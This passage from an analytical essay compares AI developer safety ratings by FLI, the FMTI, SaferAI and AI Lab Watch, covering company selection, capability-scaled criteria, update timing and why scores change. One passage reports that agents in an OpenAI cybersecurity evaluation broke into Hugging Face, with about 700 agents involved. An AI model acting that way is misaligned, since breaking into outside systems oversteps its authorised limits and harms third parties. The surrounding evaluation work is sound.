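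Smaller developers have a better case when they argue that some risks don't apply to them. Cohere's framework leaves out nuclear risks and the risk of AI copying itself, because Cohere considers the research on them immature. SaferAI has a criterion for justifying such omissions, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on it. Immature research is a weak excuse, since it is equally a reason for caution. If a company with a less capable model instead tests the model, shows that it can't copy itself, and leaves out safeguards against self-copying, a rater should give the company full credit.

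FLI's F for Mistral is harder to explain by the company's size. Uplift trials and outside testers are expensive, but outsiders ran the benchmarks, and Mistral Large 3 came last of the eight models on all four suites. It scored 40% on AIR-Bench, where every other model scored at least 77%. Publishing the framework it promised at Seoul would also cost Mistral little.

### Choosing which companies to rate

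Mistral's last place also depends on FLI's decision to include it. FLI selects companies mainly by capability, using the Arena leaderboard from 11 April 2026, but it also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day. FLI kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment in advanced research, and DeepSeek released V4 after the selection date.

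Choosing companies by capability suits a rating of catastrophic risk, since the strongest models are likely to be the most dangerous. Choosing them by region makes the rating more useful to regulators, who want to know about domestic companies. Combining the two criteria makes the ranking harder to interpret. Mistral is the only European company rated, and if it was included because of its region, it is being compared with companies that qualified on capability and probably have far more money. FLI describes Mistral's last place as "European dissonance", given the EU's lead in regulation, but one company is too small a sample to support a conclusion about Europe.

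SaferAI scores only published frameworks, which leaves out every Chinese developer. The study of the White House commitments covers the companies that signed them, none of which is Chinese.

### Exclusion, tiers and requirements that scale with capability

Raters can most simply deal with a criterion that doesn't suit some companies by leaving it out for them. This works for watermarking, because a company whose models don't generate images can't add to the supply of fake ones. It doesn't work when a company has given up a control but the danger that control addressed remains.

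Suppose a rater uses ten criteria, three of which concern guarding weights, monitoring use and protecting safeguards. A closed developer, Alder, meets one of these three and five of the other seven, so it scores 60%. It then releases its weights and changes nothing else.

| Treatment of the three criteria after release | Calculation | Alder's score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failed | 5 / 10 | 50% |
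| Leave them out | 5 / 7 | 71% |
| Give full marks by default | 8 / 10 | 80% |

If the rater leaves the criteria out or gives full marks for them, Alder can raise its score by abandoning its weakest safeguards. If the rater counts them as failed, Alder loses points even if its model is harmless, which was the objection to AI Lab Watch.

A rater could instead rank companies in separate tiers, for example with frontier developers in one table and smaller ones in another. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend tailoring voluntary commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain. A 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. Tiers work well for stable differences like these but less well for capability, because one release can move a company across the boundary, as DeepSeek's might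 have if it had come before FLI's selection date. Readers could also take first place among smaller developers as an endorsement of a company that would score poorly in the main table.

The third remedy is to apply one rule to every developer, with requirements that depend on what the model can do. The White House commitments show how much the threshold for coverage matters. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to a company well behind the frontier. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, so the same company had to meet every commitment for a model that might pose little danger.

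It would be better to base requirements on how dangerous a model is. For example, a rule could require safeguards that users cannot remove if the model would give meaningful help in making a biological weapon without them. A small developer with a weak model could satisfy this rule by publishing one test. An open-weight developer could release a weak model freely but would have to keep a dangerous model's weights private. A Chinese developer could show compliance by citing a state requirement that regulators enforce.

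A company could avoid triggering the rule by never testing its models. A rater can close this loophole by assuming that an untested model is dangerous if models of similar general ability have crossed the threshold, until the developer or a credible outsider shows otherwise. Companies that can't afford the tests could rely on a government institute or a laboratory such as Shanghai's. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral might still score low at first, but each could raise its score by publishing specific test results, without imitating a closed American company.

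## How often to rate, and what a change in score means

Most raters work in editions. They collect evidence until a cut-off date, score it, publish the scores, and leave them unchanged until the next edition. For example, if DeepSeek published tests of V4 for biological and chemical risks tomorrow, its F for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index would stand until the next edition. A rater can instead keep a website and update a company's score whenever it learns something new.

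### Editions and continuous updating

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes its ratings twice a year and produces them quickly. For the December 2025 edition, it sent out its survey on 13 October, stopped collecting evidence on 8 November and gave its reviewers from 10 to 20 November to grade. It published the grades on 2 December, when the newest evidence was 24 days old.

The 2025 FMTI took a year. Wan and colleagues designed indicators from January to March, had outsiders review them, and gave companies four to six weeks to write reports. They scored the reports in July and August, then discussed the scores with the companies. During this process, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators. A faster rater would have published without most of those changes.

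The drawback was that the results were out of date when published. Companies had chosen their flagship models in May, but the results came out on 9 December, so the FMTI scored OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, while FLI had graded GPT-5 and Grok 4 a week earlier. FLI's grades were also out of date by then. In the 24 days after its cut-off, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, xAI released Grok 4.1, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

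AI Lab Watch had no cut-off date. When it launched on 30 April 2024, *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described it as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". One person can change a score in an afternoon, without convening a panel or waiting for companies to reply, but the work accumulates. In May 2025 Stein-Perlman redid all of the scorecard's content from scratch. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* also announced a second site, on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, with tentative plans to cover safeguards as well. The second site was last updated on 1 September 2025 and the scorecard on 15 September, less than four months after the relaunch.

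When such a site stops being updated, its scores still look current to anyone who doesn't check the date. Other raters that use its data also have to update it themselves. FLI, for example, still uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, but its staff now have to add whatever companies have published since.

Even while a rater keeps up continuous updating, its ranking can compare scores from different months. The rater may have last checked one company in June and another in February. A date beside each score would at least let readers see this.

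For raters that publish editions, the age of the evidence depends on the lag between cut-off and publication, *L*, and on the interval between editions, *T*. If people consult the rating at a steady rate, the average age of the evidence they read is

*L* + *T* / 2,

and the oldest is *L* + *T*. With a lag of one month and an interval of six, which is roughly FLI's schedule, the average is four months and the maximum seven. The FMTI had a lag of seven months, counting from the choice of flagships. If it came out every year, the average would be 13 months and the maximum 19. Halving the lag would cut the average to 9.5 months, while publishing twice as often would cut it only to ten, so the researchers would gain slightly more from faster scoring than from extra editions.

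### What the July 2026 grades miss

The evidence cutoff for FLI's latest edition was 3 June 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. The attack is directly relevant to FLI's indicators on serious incidents and on controlling models inside the company, but it happened too late to affect OpenAI's published grades.

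The Future of Life Institute's July report makes its evidence cut-off easy to overlook because the introduction discusses two later events: an interview that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave on 10 June, and subsequent government restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader could reasonably assume that the evidence sheets covered both.

At least eight of the nine companies had a newer model by 5 December than the one on FLI's sheet for dangerous-capability tests.

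| | Model on FLI's sheet | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Neon |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.3 |
| DeepSeek | V4 | V4.1 Flash |
| Z.ai | GLM 5 | GLM 5.1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral Large 4 |

Anthropic and OpenAI announced their newer models in November 2026, and Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reviewed Gemini 4 Neon the same month. The Next Web reported the release of Mistral's newer model in October, and TechNode mentioned DeepSeek's in December. The newer models from xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud already existed when FLI stopped collecting evidence, since FLI used their benchmark scores.

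Evidence about a model can still be useful after its successor is released. Tests on GLM 5 are probably good evidence about GLM 5.1, but tests on GPT-5.5 are much weaker evidence about a model two generations later.

Policies go out of date too. Anyone who cites SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic in December is citing a score for version 2.2 of the company's policy, which has been out of force for about ten months and still contained the pause commitment.

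### The FMTI's fall from 58 to 40

A company's score can change because the company changed, because the rater changed its criteria, or because different people judged it. An industry average can also change because the rater covered different companies. Readers can't tell from the published number alone which of these happened.

The average FMTI score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by four members of the index team, mentions that the criteria changed but presents the fall as a real loss of transparency. Comparing only the nine companies in both editions is fairer. The 2024 scores below come from Bommasani and colleagues' edition.

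| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

These nine companies fell by about six points on average, compared with 17 for the index as a whole. The other 11 points come from the change of companies. Five companies that had averaged 63 in 2024 were missing in 2025, including Microsoft, which declined to take part, and Stability AI, which did not reply. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI replaced them and averaged 21.5. Including the new companies gives a better picture of the industry, but their low scores do not show that any company became more secretive.

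The remaining six points could still be due to the new criteria. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. They deliberately made some stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in any clear way, but now it has to list those it specifically worked on in the later stages of training. Other changes made points easier to get. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources, and can earn credit for explaining that a supplier holds the information they lack. So it isn't clear how much the new criteria lowered scores overall, or for whom.

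The evidence of a real decline in openness is strongest for Meta. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so the source of the evidence did not change, and according to Stanford HAI, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs also became less open when it stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. The new edition still includes all three, so these missing disclosures plausibly account for three of the nine points AI21 lost.

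Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret, because Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but the researchers wrote the 2025 one. Mistral had also switched from an open-weight flagship model to a closed one. OpenAI wrote its own report both times, so a change in who wrote the report can't explain its 14-point fall, but the new criteria could.

Amazon's two-point change means very little, because the two people who independently scored each company disagreed on about 11 indicators per company before settling their differences. Amazon may have become more open if the new criteria were harder for it to meet.

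The score increases at IBM and Writer are better evidence of change than most of the decreases, because stricter criteria would have lowered their scores. The figures support the claims that Meta became less transparent and IBM became more transparent, but they don't establish a general decline.

### FLI's grades between December and July

FLI changed much less between its last two editions. It kept all 35 indicators and added two, both in the current harms domain. The last column of this table compares only the letter grades in the other five domains, whose indicators did not change.

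| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Change without current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | +0.32 |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | −0.60 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | −0.60 |

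The new indicators did not cause the large falls, since xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai fell at least as far without them. Letter grades exaggerate some falls because an F counts as zero. Within the current harms category, four companies' grades rose and two fell.

The judges are a more likely cause. Two of the panel's eight members, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, left and Robert Trager joined, though FLI describes the panel as largely unchanged. One generous or harsh judge could move a company's total by about 0.25, enough to explain the changes at Meta and Z.ai but not those at xAI and DeepSeek.

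In governance, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all dropped from a D to an F on the same four indicators. It would be odd for three companies in two countries to weaken their governance so much in seven months. Anthropic and Meta improved in the same domain, so the panel did not become harsher towards everyone. A change in how reviewers treated missing evidence, which they disagreed about in July, could explain the drops. If one reviewer gave a D when there was little to evaluate and their successor gave an F, grades would fall this way even if the companies changed nothing.

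Reviewers may also have raised their standard for good reason. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ in risk assessment, although the indicators were the same and reviewers praised the breadth of OpenAI's tests. As models become more dangerous, the same amount of testing gives less assurance, so a lower grade can be right even if the testing didn't get worse.

The two most prominent changes in FLI's ranking were Meta's rise from sixth to fourth and xAI's drop from fourth to seventh. Both coincide with a change in whether the company answered the survey. Meta answered in 2026 after declining in 2025, and xAI did the reverse. Survey participation can't explain every change, because DeepSeek fell further than xAI without answering in either year. Meta had also published a detailed safety report on Muse Spark, which is a real improvement in what outsiders can check.

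Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is a clearer case of a company changing. In December, FLI recorded that Anthropic had promised to publish the policy soon. By July, Anthropic had published it, and its governance grade rose from a B- to a B.

Ranks are an even worse guide to change than scores. Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth to sixth while its score fell by 0.11, because xAI and DeepSeek fell further. In December only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, so small changes could easily reorder those companies. Adding Mistral changed no other company's score, but it kept DeepSeek out of last place and lowered the overall average from 1.39 to 1.27.

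### Rescoring and a fixed core

A rater can separate a change in the developer from a change in the rules by rescoring old evidence under the new rules. For example, if a developer's score falls from 60 to 45 between two editions, the rater can score both years' evidence under both the old and new rules.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old evidence | 60 | 48 |
| New evidence | 56 | 45 |

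Alder's score fell by 4 points under the old rules and by 3 under the new ones. The change in rules accounts for the other 11 or 12 points of the 15-point fall.

The FMTI could not cleanly rescore the 2024 reports on all 100 of the 2025 indicators. Companies had no reason in 2024 to answer questions nobody had asked, such as where they got synthetic training data, so their old reports would score too low under the new rules. But 45 of the 2025 indicators are identical to old ones or derived from them. Rescoring the nine returning companies on those 45 would take 405 scores, less than a third of the 1,300 in the full edition.

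A panel can test its own consistency in a similar way. FLI could include two companies' December sheets with the July ones and ask reviewers to grade them again. If the new grades were lower than the original ones, the standard had risen. Reviewers would recognise the older model names, so the test would not be blind, but it would still be better than guessing.

Keeping a fixed core of indicators reduces the need for rescoring, but raters must be able to measure those indicators again. In 2025 FLI dropped two indicators that relied on one-off tests by the UK's AI Safety Institute and Cisco, because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, which the center ran on the latest models.

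Freezing the whole rubric would be a mistake, though. The original FMTI indicators predate several of the practices that matter most now, and the new ones seem easier to apply. Two scorers agreed on 89.4% of scores in 2025, up from 85.3%. With the same correction for chance as before, kappa rose from about 0.70 to 0.78. A rater could publish one score for the core, so that readers can compare results over time, and another for the full set, to describe the company now.

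Any claim about the industry should likewise come with an average over the companies rated in both editions. FLI sometimes keeps a company for an extra edition after its models fall behind, as it did with Meta in December 2025. Without that grade, nobody could have measured Meta's improvement.

### Updates between editions

Some events are important enough to justify rescoring before the next edition. A rater could commit in advance to rescoring the affected indicators when a company releases a new flagship model, rewrites its safety framework or has a serious incident.

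Policy changes are the easiest to score. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, a scorer with SaferAI's checklist could have compared the two texts and, within days, rescored the criteria that had changed. Incidents take longer because the first reports are often incomplete. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, FLI could have marked two of OpenAI's indicators as under review and asked its panel to reconsider them once METR had reported.

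New models are the hardest to keep up with because there are so many. A panel that regraded a company after every flagship release would have had four companies to regrade in the 24 days after FLI's November cut-off. Staff could instead check a few simple facts on the day of release, such as whether the company published a system card and whether outsiders had finished testing. Prompt checks also catch failures that a later check would miss. A rater who looked for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card months afterwards would find it but not notice that it was late.

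Raters can automate part of the monitoring. The FMTI's AI agent did best on information scattered across many web pages, such as usage policies, and worst on information that required reading a few long documents closely. A rater could have an agent check for changes every day and have people read the new frameworks and system cards.

Unscheduled updates also make it harder for companies to time policy changes around the ratings. A company that knows the cut-off date can publish a strong policy the week before, weaken it the week after, and keep the higher score for half a year. But updates can introduce bias if bad news usually prompts them, because the company in the headlines is reassessed while its competitors aren't. When an incident leads the rater to ask a new question about one company, it should ask the same question about all of them. The rater should also keep the scores from each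 full edition unchanged and show the updated ones separately, so that later comparisons start from scores with a common date.
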